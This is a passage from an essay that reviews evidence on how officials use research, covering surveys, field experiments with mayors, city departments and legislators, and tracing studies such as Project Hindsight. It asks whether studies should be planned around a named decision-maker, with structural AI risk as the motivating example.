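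Time also changes the calculation, because some choices are hard to undo. Suppose the 80% study takes a year, and a ministry that prepares a year late gains 54 from a fall instead of 60. Waiting for the result is then worth about 11.6 on average, slightly more than the 11 from preparing at once. If preparing late gains only 50, waiting is worth 10.6, so the ministry should prepare at once.

The effect is larger in the case of the two firms. If the regulator permits delegation during the study, and the firms dismiss managers they can never replace, a finding that c is 2 arrives too late and the study is worth nothing. If the regulator holds delegation back until the result is in, the study keeps its full value of 1, less whatever the firms lose by the delay. So when a harm may be irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear disempowerment could be, a study can be worthless unless somebody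 first acts to keep the choice open.

Health authorities have a compromise for this situation, which is to recommend a treatment only as part of a programme that gathers evidence about it. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) considers when NICE should do this. A regulator of AI could similarly permit delegation in a few firms, on condition that they keep their managers and report their costs. The regulator could then learn c while the decision was still reversible.

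## Surveys and interviews: how officials say they use research

A study's value to a ministry depends partly on how often the ministry acts on what it reads. Researchers have been asking officials about this since the 1970s. Most officials say that research influences their work, but few can name a decision that it changed.

### Twenty evaluations that nobody had planned to use

Michael Quinn Patton's follow-up of 20 US federal health evaluations is one of the earliest of these studies. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (Cousins and Leithwood, 1986), a review of 65 such studies, lists Patton's sample as 60 project officers, decision-makers and evaluators. Patton and a group of students asked them what impact the evaluation had had on any aspect of the programme, including funding, decisions and "thinking about the program". Of those who answered, 78% of decision-makers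 and 90% of evaluators said it had had an impact. Patton and the students also asked about effects beyond the programme, such as on legislation or general thinking on the issues, and 80% of decision-makers and 70% of evaluators reported an effect.

None of the 20 evaluations led directly and immediately to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, a pilot programme closed after bad results, but its administrator, who had hoped for good ones, gave the evaluation only "about a third of the weight" in that decision. An official with 29 years in government gave a more typical answer. He said the evaluation had resolved his advisory committee's doubts, and his office later changed how it chose what to work on. He could not say whether the evaluation had caused the change or strengthened his existing resolve. Another respondent said that people close to a programme were making changes before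 the findings came out.

Most respondents were satisfied with how these evaluations were used, although nobody had planned that use. A supporter of the addressee test could point out that the evaluations produced no major decisions. The study can't settle the matter, because it included no evaluations whose use had been planned. The first question was also very broad, and people who have sat through an evaluation of their own programme will rarely say that it had no effect on their thinking.

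### Does it help to name a decision-maker?

Shea (1991), a doctoral thesis in psychology at the University of Windsor, provides such a comparison. In autumn 1988 Shea mailed a questionnaire to every member of the Canadian Evaluation Society and of the evaluation section of the Canadian Psychological Association, and 68% replied. Shea also mailed the heads of 135 university departments, of whom 21% replied. Most of the 332 respondents were evaluators, so they were reporting on what other people had done with their work.

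Evaluators reported some kind of use in 98% of cases. They reported conceptual use in 65%, instrumental use in 55%, and persuasive use (close to what other writers call symbolic use) in 40%. Patton's summary, given in the first section, links naming a decision-maker to more instrumental use, and more instrumental use to less conceptual use. Evaluators who had spent more hours with programme staff also reported more instrumental use.

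Of the surveys discussed here, Shea's comes closest to checking the addressee test directly. The test's first step is to name the actor, and Shea could compare evaluations in which someone had done this with evaluations in which nobody had. Because Shea counted the kinds of use separately, the data also indicate what a researcher might lose by planning around a decision.

The comparison shows only a correlation. A pending decision, or a small programme that one person runs, makes it easier both to name somebody and to get instrumental use. The same evaluator also reported both the naming and the use, and an evaluator who remembers a project as a success may remember its planning more favourably. Naming somebody meets only part of the addressee test, which also requires the researcher to write down what that person would do after each result. Shea's abstract is more cautious than Patton's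 summary. In it, Shea claims only "partial support" for the importance of a key decision-maker, and reports that the factors linked to use in American studies did not hold in the Canadian sample.

The trade-off between instrumental and conceptual use may also be smaller than it looks. If the three kinds of use were unrelated, Shea's percentages imply that about 14% of evaluations would show all three and about 9% would show none. Respondents reported all three for 10% and none for 2%. Many may have ticked only the kind that fitted best, which would make the kinds look like alternatives even if they often occur together.

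Later evidence on contact between researchers and officials is also modest. Ouimet, Bédard and colleagues surveyed analysts in the Quebec government for *Correlates of consulting research evidence among policy analysts in government ministries*. Direct dealings with academics were among the factors most closely associated with consulting academic work, but the association was only very slightly stronger than for other factors, such as access to bibliographic databases. Consulting an article also does not mean acting on it.

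### Officials who do not think they make decisions

The sociologist Carol Weiss, who published Patton's findings in a 1977 book, doubted that decisions were the right place to look for the use of research. In an article that year, she argued that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) draws mainly on interviews with 155 people in high-level positions in federal, state and local mental health agencies. Weiss and two colleagues asked them whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions on the job, and in what ways.

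| Answer | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| No, never | 11% |
| Not consciously | 22% |
| Yes, but described no way of using it | 10% |
| Yes, and described general uses | 50% |
| Yes, and described specific uses | 7% |

The 7% could connect a finding to an action. One federal official said that data showing most alcoholics could be treated as out-patients had shifted the agency's emphasis away from in-patient care. The 50% talked about keeping up with the field, setting a general direction, or feeling surer about a policy. Weiss writes that the interviewers pressed for details to the point of nagging and still got few. When asked for the title of a useful study, 72% named one, but many found this difficult and some took a title off the bookshelf.

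Weiss called this process "knowledge creep". Officials absorb ideas from research along with what they learn from colleagues, newspapers and their own experience, and afterwards they cannot separate the sources. Nathan Caplan, who led a study of US federal officials in the same period, came to a similar view. According to Cousins and Leithwood, the study sampled 204 political appointees and senior civil servants and counted the instances of use each one reported. In a passage Weiss quotes, Caplan and two co-authors object to their own method because an official who names an instance of use has to pull one idea out of a whole picture of a problem, and would not have remembered the idea without the picture.

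Many of the officials interviewed did not believe that they made decisions, which is more awkward for the addressee test. In trial interviews, a question about the decisions they made caused so much discomfort that Weiss's team dropped it and asked instead about "the main functions of your job". Federal officials said that Congress decided and they wrote guidelines. State officials said they passed the money on, and local directors said that everyone else's rules left them little choice. People at the top felt that they were approving what their staff had already settled.

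Weiss thought they were partly right, because policy often accumulates without anyone choosing it. In one of her examples, a local programme calls a federal agency to ask what to do when too many people apply, and a staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Three more cities call, staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. Nobody knew they were making a choice, so research could have influenced it only through what the first staff member already knew.

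A researcher who applied the first line of the test by asking officials at these agencies who would decide might have heard "not me" at every level. The study would then fail the strict form of the test. Much of structural AI risk also lacks a clear decision-maker. If a hundred offices each let software draft their routine replies, a government may delegate a good deal of judgement without ever deciding to.

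The officials were clearer about when they looked for research. Of those surveyed, 79% said they did so at least sometimes, and 21% said they never or almost never did, though Weiss did not check how often they actually looked. They gave four main occasions: entering a new field, facing an expensive or important decision, advising another agency on an unfamiliar matter, and needing authority for a position that others might attack. The first favours foundational inquiry, because officials entering a new field look for existing work, and a study started then will often finish too late.

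### Seven meanings of "use"

Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sorts the ways people talk about the use of research into seven models (summarised on AcaWiki). The right-hand column of the table below applies the strict form of the addressee test to each model.

| Model | How research reaches policy | Would such a study pass the strict form? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | Basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application | Not at the basic stage |
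| Problem-solving | Policymakers agree on a goal, and research helps them choose the means | Yes |
| Interactive | Researchers, journalists, politicians and interest groups pool what they know | Rarely, since no one person chooses |
| Political | People who have already taken a side use findings as ammunition | Only if somebody is still undecided |
| Tactical | An agency points to the fact that research is under way, to deflect criticism or gain prestige | No |
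| Enlightenment | Concepts and generalisations spread and change how people think | No |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy both follow the ideas of their time | No |

Weiss thought that most social research influences policy through enlightenment. She called the hope that commissioned studies will settle decisions "wildly optimistic" and listed the conditions this would require. Somebody must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have worked out which information. The findings must fit the circumstances, be clear and well supported, arrive on time, make sense to the reader, and not offend strong political interests. Studies that do have a direct effect, she wrote, usually affect "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

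The sheet of paper described in the first section covers roughly the first half of Weiss's list. It has lines for the actor, the options and the date, but none for political interests. Researchers who want to change a particular decision could add one. Weiss's pessimism gives them a reason to use the test, since it is better to drop a study early if it will reach a decision only through a rare coincidence. That pessimism is a reason against the test only for people with a different purpose.

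Weiss was more direct about this in 1987, in a speech to the American Evaluation Association. Evaluators had been hearing for years that they should identify the key decision-maker, involve that person in the planning, and study only what that person could change. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, allows that this sometimes works, particularly in relatively small programmes where people's interests do not diverge much. In larger ones she thought it only partly useful, for five reasons:

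- Policy comes out of a contest between interests, so there is seldom one person to inform.
- No evaluation answers everything a decision-maker has to worry about, such as cost or who will object.
- Many decisions happen without a formal process.
- People often cannot say what information they need. Weiss found that educators asked for pupils' test scores whatever the question was.
- Staff and clients are comfortable with the programme as it is.

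The fourth reason is a problem for Patton's simulation of use. In a simulation, people react to a specific invented result, which is easier than saying what they would like to know, but they must still foresee their own needs. The fifth led Weiss to observe that the main users of an evaluation usually turned out to be people at high levels, people at other sites, or people considering a similar programme, rather than those who ran the programme under study. A researcher who had named the programme's manager as the addressee would therefore usually have named the wrong person.

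In *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, a paper for an American foundation that funds research on young people, Davies and Nutley (2008) quote an earlier warning that researchers and funders sometimes construct users "of their own making" and then believe in them. The user named on the first line of the sheet can be invented in this way, which is a good reason to telephone the person.

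The best counterexample to Weiss comes from the US Congress, which has hundreds of members with opposing interests. In the late 1970s Paul Hill ran a major evaluation that Congress had ordered from the National Institute of Education, and it led to many specific changes in federal education law. In an explanation reproduced by Patton, the evaluation researcher Laura Leviton says that Hill had worked on the congressional staff, consulted members and staff throughout, and looked for findings on questions where the parties could still negotiate. His team even supplied wording for the amendments. So a study can serve a divided collective body and still be instrumental. But Leviton also notes that years of debate in Congress had already sharply framed the questions. For gradual disempowerment, much of that conceptual work remains to be done.

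### Larger samples

Three projects have since tried to measure use on a bigger scale, and each counts something different.

A group at Laval University in Quebec surveyed both researchers and officials. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) analysed replies from 1,129 Canadian social scientists to a postal survey in the winter of 1998. Their questionnaire set out six stages: the scholar sent results to practitioners, and the practitioners read and understood them, cited them, tried to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and applied them. The main barrier was the first stage, sending results to anyone at all. This is easy to fix, and the addressee test probably helps, since a researcher who has named an addressee knows where to send the results. The answers about the higher stages are harder to believe, because scholars have little way of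 knowing whether an official understood their paper.

In *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials. They found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant role at the same time, and that the extent of use varied a great deal between policy domains. They also found that a small number of factors explain each kind of use, but in different ways. These findings fit poorly with the idea that officials mostly ignore research until a decision comes up, or that they hardly ever use it for decisions. According to a National Academies review, work the Quebec group published in 2003 found that use of university research was highest in education and information technology.

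In the second project, which the William T. Grant Foundation describes, investigators studied how US legislators and their staff used research in making policy on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. They found 6,684 instances of research use and observed conceptual use in 68% of them. One aide said in an interview that she looked for research mainly to bring a new perspective to how her team thought about an issue. Examining thousands of instances has an advantage over asking 155 people for a general impression, but the result still depends on how the investigators distinguished the kinds of use.

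The third project, *Scholarly Citations in Canadian Policy Documents* (Claveau, 2025), uses citations in policy documents, rather than officials' own accounts, to measure how much governments at different levels in Canada use scholarly research and whether they use it more than they did 20 years ago. Claveau found that around 35% of federal policy documents cite scholarly work, a share that has been fairly stable since 2014. The provinces, the territories and the City of Toronto cite very little, and less than they used to. How much a document cited scholarly work depended much more on its source than on its subject. About 30% of the citations were to Canadian research, although Canada produces roughly 2% of the world's scholarly output.

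The last two results can help a researcher choose an addressee. A report on AI and employment is more likely to be cited in a federal document than in a provincial one, and a government seems more willing to cite work from its own country. The study also found that the cited research was getting older, which it interpreted as a sign that the government was paying less attention to current findings. Weiss's account suggests that ideas may instead take a long time to reach the people who write policy.

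Citations do not depend on officials' memory or politeness, but they miss much of what Weiss described. Officials cite a study they looked up to defend a budget, but not an idea they absorbed ten years ago. One of Weiss's respondents admitted to caring about references only when preparing testimony for Congress. Citation counts therefore probably favour symbolic use and undercount conceptual use.

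None of these studies singled out officials who work on AI. The officials Weiss studied worked in mental health agencies in the 1970s, and the obesity study covers an issue with a long record of published data. Amara and colleagues found differences between policy domains, which is a reason not to apply any of the percentages to a ministry considering AI for the first time.

### What people count as use

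The figures are also hard to compare because the studies counted different things. Patton counted the decision-makers and evaluators who reported an impact, Shea counted evaluations, Weiss counted officials, the obesity study counted instances, and Claveau counted documents. The similarity between Shea's 65% for conceptual use and the obesity study's 68% therefore doesn't show that their findings agree.

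Nearly all the evidence comes from people describing themselves or their own work. Cousins and Leithwood note that the retrospective studies they reviewed relied mainly on the memories of decision-makers, sponsors and evaluators. Investigators also defined use differently. Some counted only support for a particular decision, some included the education of decision-makers, and some counted merely thinking about the results. The strictest definition, as Landry and colleagues describe it, requires one study to have led to a decision that would not have happened otherwise. It is doubtful that even the closure of Patton's pilot programme meets that definition.

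Politeness pushes the figures up, since few officials like to tell an academic that research is useless. Forgetting pushes them down, and so does unknowing use. Davies and Nutley stress that organisations build research into their procedures and tools, so staff use it without being aware of it. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. A recent review by Nelson and colleagues still concludes that much policy-relevant social science is never used, and that many officials do not find much of it useful.

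### Easy to claim and hard to check

If conceptual use is the more common kind, the strict form of the test leaves out most of what research does for officials. A study that would change how a ministry sees a problem fails the test when no decision is pending. A study that passes gets no credit for anything officials learn from it beyond the decision in hand. The test is also no help where policy builds up through small steps, because nobody there can fill in the first line.

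This does not mean that funders should move money to foundational research. How often a kind of use occurs is a poor guide to its value, and one finding that leads officials to close a harmful programme may be worth more than a hundred that give them a sense of the field. The evaluations in Patton's and Shea's samples all studied particular programmes, yet they produced plenty of conceptual use. The research that Weiss's officials found useful included surveys of local need and reports of which treatments worked. A study planned around a decision may therefore also produce some new understanding. The surveys do not show that work with no decision in view would have given officials more.

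The harder objection is that anybody can claim conceptual use. Because the definition requires that no particular decision followed, it also fits a study that had no effect. Landry and colleagues cite the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. Weiss conceded that a sceptic might dismiss some of her respondents' answers as courtesy to the interviewer. She argued that the rest of their interviews made those answers credible, which is reasonable but leaves the reader relying on her judgement.

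Attempts to measure conceptual use have made little progress. Research Impact Canada describes a scale that measures how often knowledge of best practice gives people new information, raises awareness, helps change their minds, gives them new ideas, or helps them make sense of things. Its developers tested it only on English-speaking healthcare aides in Canadian nursing homes, and its items are so broad that a good magazine could also score highly. Enlightenment can also spread mistakes. Weiss warned that sensational findings get attention that sounder ones do not, and that supporters of almost any policy can find research to back it.

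A researcher can answer part of this objection by saying in advance what the new understanding would look like. The Inter-American Development Bank study mentioned in the first section separated real decentralisation from the kind in which the central government keeps the money. Its evaluators could have predicted that the bank would treat the two separately in later plans, and then checked. An economist who proposes a measure of how much people still influence investment could name the ministry whose reports should use it within five years, and agree to count the project as a failure if none of them do. The wide form of the test already requires a stated route, and a prediction like this gives a sceptic something to check.

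The check would sometimes miss real influence, since officials often don't say where their ideas came from. The researcher can also look beyond citations. If an agency adds a question to its procurement form about who will be able to overrule a system, staff will answer it every week without knowing who first thought of it, but the researcher can find it by reading the form.

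## Experiments: whether decision-makers change course when results arrive

Interviews capture what officials remember and are willing to admit. In an experiment, researchers give a finding to randomly chosen officials, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do afterwards. Over the past decade, economists and political scientists have run such experiments with mayors, city departments and legislators.

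The addressee test requires distinguishing adoption from the response to results. Adoption is how often officials put a recommended change into practice, and the response to results is how much more often they do so after a favourable result than after an unfavourable one. A researcher who fills in the right-hand column of the sheet is predicting the response to results, but most of these experiments measure only adoption.

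### Mayors who paid for findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are close to ideal addressees because voters elect them directly and they control pre-school education, preventive health care and local taxes.

In one experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, used a tablet during conference breaks to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them to see the result of a real trial from Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan or the United States as a whole. The average bid was 45 tickets, which Hjort and colleagues valued at about US$36 by comparing tickets with gift cards. The tablet then drew a price and showed the result to anyone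 who had bid at least that much. The price was zero for 80 to 90% of participants, so most of those who had bid little also saw a result.

Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read that the trial had found 0.1 would typically settle near 0.3. Officials gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, but no more to trials from developing countries than to American ones. They changed their estimates about as readily after disappointing news as after encouraging news. Those who ended up with higher expectations also bid more for advice on setting up a programme. This supports the addressee test, since the study's findings affected what the officials wanted to do next.

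This evidence is limited because the tablet recorded beliefs within minutes and the officials were bidding lottery tickets, not public money. About 28% did not change their estimate, but the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so it could not record smaller changes. Hjort and colleagues also note that in a similar exercise at World Bank workshops, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to good news than to bad. If that is the usual pattern, officials will drop failing policies less often than they take up successful ones.

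The other experiment tested whether a finding changes policy. At a 2016 conference for newly elected and re-elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The instructor presented trials in which such letters had raised tax payments and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Callers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points, and tax officials reported the same increase as mayors did. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors stayed away, being invited raised adoption by only about 4 points.

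Every mayor who attended heard that reminder letters work, so the experiment measures adoption, not how mayors respond to different results. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The 10-point effect is therefore closer to the value of implementation than to the value of a new study.

### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) compares what officials did after good and bad results. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies behavioural science to public services, helped US cities run randomised trials of small changes to letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent a simplified letter to some people with unpaid traffic fines and its usual letter to others. Across the trials, the changes raised the share of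 people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17% on average.

These trials ought to pass the addressee test easily. City staff helped design each one, dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and tested only changes that the city could plausibly adopt. Afterwards they received a short report in plain language. Years later some staff still mentioned the results, and 14 out of 15 remembered them correctly.

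DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department whether it had used the tested version since its trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%). The team also asked 118 people, mostly researchers but including staff of behavioural science units and government workers, to forecast the answers. Their average forecast for overall adoption was close, at 32%, but they did much worse at predicting adoption after each kind of result. A shorter brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) gives the counts.

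| Result of the trial | Trials | Changes the city adopted | Adoption rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 24 | 6 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 10 | 30% | 47% |

Cities adopted clear successes and failures at nearly the same rate, though the forecasters expected them to adopt successes about four times as often. Cities were somewhat more sensitive to the size of the effect. They adopted 17% of the changes with effects in the lowest third and 38% of those in the highest, compared with forecasts of 13% and 49%. The 21-point difference between the actual rates could have arisen by chance in a sample this small.

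The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing communications (67%) and 6 of 52 new communications (12%). The gap was 55 percentage points, whereas the forecasters had expected 11 and government workers 22.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that posts a yearly letter about business taxes already has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can easily change the wording. If a city sent a letter only for a trial, someone has to decide to start sending it again. After trials of new communications, cities that did not adopt the change usually sent nothing at all. They let two of these communications lapse even though each had raised the outcome by more than 20 points. Postage does not explain the gap, which was the same for emails.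 The gap also appeared between trials within a single city.

The researchers then surveyed staff from cities that had not adopted a successful change, along with officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. One respondent said that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so it got dropped unless a manager expected it.

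### Why the adoption rate can mislead

Suppose a new letter is equally likely to have a payoff of 10 or −10 for a city, and a trial would reveal which. Without the trial, the city's average payoff is 0, however often it adopts such letters. With the trial, the average is 5 multiplied by the difference between its adoption rate after good results and its rate after bad ones. A city gains nothing from the trial if it adopts every letter or none. A city that always follows the result gains 5 on average, while one that adopts after 30% of good results and 25% of bad ones gains 0.25.

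The labour ministry in the earlier example lost most of its study's value for the same reason. An adoption rate of 27% is a poor measure of whether a trial was worth running, because a city could reach that figure by following the evidence or by ignoring it. So a study can be nearly worthless even to a named, willing addressee who helped design it.

The average across all 73 trials combines two very different situations. DellaVigna and colleagues report adoption rates of 45% and 90% for existing communications, and the remaining counts below follow from their totals.

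| | Result not significant, or negative | Result positive and significant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| New communication | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

Where the city already had a letter, adoption was twice as common after a clear success. At these rates, the trial in the example above is worth 2.25 to the city. For new communications, adoption was less common after a clear success, probably by chance, and a trial would be worth nothing. The top row contains only 21 trials, and if two decisions had gone the other way, the 45-point gap would have been 25. The pattern is also weaker when DellaVigna and colleagues sort the trials by size of effect instead. Still, the figures suggest that officials can respond strongly to a result when changing course takes little effort.

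A city may have good reasons to adopt a change after a poor trial result. For example, staff may prefer a clearer letter that costs nothing to send, even if it brings in no more money. But if they would have sent it whatever the result, the trial did not inform their choice.

The forecasts also bear on how a researcher fills in the sheet, since 118 informed people expected a 36-point difference between failure and clear success, and the real difference was 5 points. A researcher could get a better estimate by asking the addressee what happened after the last study that disappointed them, and who would have to change their daily work. The study has much better prospects if that person already sends the letter.

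In 22% of cases, staff reported that the city had used similar wording elsewhere or had later run its own trials. With other factors held constant, these broader uses were 26 percentage points more common after a significant result, and whether the letter had existed before made no clear difference. This pattern resembles conceptual use, and it followed the evidence more closely than adoption did. DellaVigna and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because it depends on what staff chose to mention.

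### Messengers and comparisons

A finding's effect also depends on who delivers it. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, told local governments in Spain that improving a town's Wikipedia page attracts tourists. They randomly divided 5,678 municipalities into six groups. One group received the finding from a think tank that shared the local government's ideology, another from a think tank on the opposing side, and a third from a foreign research institution with no obvious politics. Two more groups received links to newspaper articles, one in friendly newspapers and the other in opposing ones, and the last group received nothing. The researchers then checked the Wikipedia pages instead of relying on officials' reports.

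Municipalities that received the finding were 38% more likely to make the recommended changes than those that didn't, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). When the sender shared the local government's ideology, the increase was over 65% (p = 0.03). A sender from the opposing ideology had little or no effect. Officials opened the material equally often whoever had sent it, so the sender's ideology mattered after they had opened it.

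García-Hombrados and colleagues also asked 1,600 policymakers about a different policy that sounded beneficial, then showed them published research in which it had done harm. Policymakers who received the research from an ideological opponent changed their minds less than those who received it from an ally or a neutral institution. The same named official could therefore appear on the sheet as "abandon the policy" or "carry on", depending on who presents the research. A researcher who expects an unwelcome result could choose a messenger the addressee trusts before the study begins.

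Other experiments measure opinions instead of actions. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues in Good Authority, describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials in the United States saw strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely moved it. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, ran a large trial of a widely used programme that turned out not to work, and found that policymakers who had been too optimistic adjusted their views. The cities' experience is a reason to doubt that such changes in opinion will always lead to changes in policy.

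Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees to value hypothetical government programmes. The employees valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3% more. This rose to about 5% when they saw two programmes side by side, or when a programme's effects were converted into a single figure. People who see contrasting invented results together in Patton's simulation of use may therefore react more to the contrast than they would to the single result they eventually receive. An evaluator could guard against this by showing a good result to some users and a bad one to others, then comparing what each group says it would do.

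### Legislators and AI policy

The experiment closest to AI governance measured legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. They counted who clicked a link, registered for a webinar or attended one.

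The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that legislators who received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and those who received stories engaged 34% more. Legislators were as interested in ethical questions as in economic competition. Engagement was higher in well-staffed legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy.

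The higher engagement in states new to AI fits what Carol Weiss's officials said about looking for research when they entered a new field. It somewhat supports the wide form of the test, because these legislators wanted background before they had a bill to vote on. But a click does not show how a legislator would vote, and the emails did not report a finding that could have come out either way. If a story about one arrest attracts as much interest as a fact sheet, interest in a topic does not show that a legislator would act differently on different evidence about it. Schiff and Schiff also ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard much less about AI.

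Politicians look at measurements at least as readily as at other kinds of information. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 Danish election candidates were invited to read a report on a social problem. Each invitation highlighted public opinion, attention from rival parties, news stories, or statistics on the problem. Candidates opened the reports most often when the invitation highlighted statistics (26.9%) or public opinion (26.5%). This is mildly encouraging for an economist who hopes to measure how much influence people retain over the economy, though opening the report would be only the first step toward changing course.

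### Cheap changes with one owner

Researchers chose these policies because they were easy to adopt. A reminder letter, a reworded email and an edit to Wikipedia cost very little, offend almost nobody and need only one office's agreement. The cities had volunteered for trials, and the Behavioural Insights Team had ruled out changes the cities would not make. These are probably the best conditions for the addressee test, yet the response to results was often close to zero.

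The effect of results may be larger for more important decisions. Few managers will spend much time on the wording of a letter, whereas Weiss's officials said they looked for research when a choice was expensive. But expensive choices also attract opposition and need more people to agree. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger, because none of them followed an expensive or contested policy through to adoption.

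These experiments are even less informative about structural risk. Each mayor could send reminder letters regardless of what other towns did. An experiment that gave a finding separately to each of the two competing firms in the earlier example would record no response, even though the same finding was useful to a regulator. None of these researchers gave a finding to a group of competitors who had to act together. They also followed their subjects for at most a few years, and Hjort and colleagues say that their design misses slower influences, such as research that gradually changes how people think.

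The finding about existing letters may apply to structural risk better than the adoption rates do. It suggests that the economist with a measure of human influence should try to add a question to a survey that the national statistics office already runs each year, because somebody would have to keep a new survey going after the first report. This suggestion extrapolates from city letters to national statistics, and it would help only once the measure exists.

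## Tracing studies: how much useful research began without a use in view

The experiments with mayors and city departments were too short to detect research that becomes useful decades later. Tracing studies cover a longer period by starting with something that works, such as a missile or a heart operation, and looking for the research that made it possible. If most of that research began with no use in view, a funder who applied the addressee test strictly would have turned much of it down. Several groups have tried to measure this share since the 1960s, and their estimates range from less than 1% to about 70%.

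### Stokes's two questions

Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, classifies research by whether the researcher is trying to understand something fundamental and whether the researcher is guided by a use. This replaces the usual line from basic to applied research with four cells, including one for research where both are true.

| | Not guided by a use | Guided by a use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
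| Does not seek it | No name | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison's electric lighting |

Stokes thought some research belonged in the unnamed cell. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes his example, the systematic observation of species behind a field guide to North American birds. The observers were curious about particular things, without a general theory or an application in mind.

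Stokes was arguing against Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bush's 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends" and urged the government to pay for it because practical benefits would follow. Stokes denied both that a search for understanding has to be free of practical aims and that knowledge flows only from science to technology. Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems, and physicists later found new quantum effects because engineers had made semiconductors so small.

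Being guided by a use is a much weaker condition than passing the strict form of the addressee test. In the 1850s a distiller in Lille asked Pasteur why some vats of beetroot juice were going sour instead of turning into alcohol. Pasteur knew who wanted the problem solved, but he could not have filled in the right-hand column of the sheet. The remedies, such as gently heating wine to stop it spoiling, came years later from what he had learned about microbes. The work would have passed the wide form if Pasteur had stated a route from the cause of the souring to what distillers might do about it.

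### Twenty weapons

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn whether its research spending had improved its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) is the final report. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, and identified the science and technology that earlier equipment had lacked. They traced each item back to "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams allowed about three months for each system, looked only at work done after 1945, and documented 710 events.

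The findings favoured directed research. For 61% of the events, the aim was to meet a requirement of a specific system. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some events from undirected basic research took 20 years or more. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had overseen the project, wrote in *Science* in 1967 that undirected research accounted for only 0.3% of the events.

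Agencies that paid for undirected research did not welcome this conclusion. According to a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a 1966 draft described the contribution of recent undirected research as "very small". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic science, expressed concern. The Department of Defense then rewrote the passage to say that research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

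The teams' definitions made a low figure likely. They classed basic research as undirected only if it did not clearly belong to a larger programme run by an agency with a mission. Work by a physicist who wanted only to understand a material could count as directed if a military programme paid the physicist's salary. The teams also recorded only what was new since the previous weapon and since 1945. That rule excluded Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, on which all these weapons depended. The report concedes that people "unversed in wave mechanics" could hardly have invented the transistor. It suggests that undirected research mainly reaches engineers through their education, since 92% of the contributors it identified had degrees in science or engineering.

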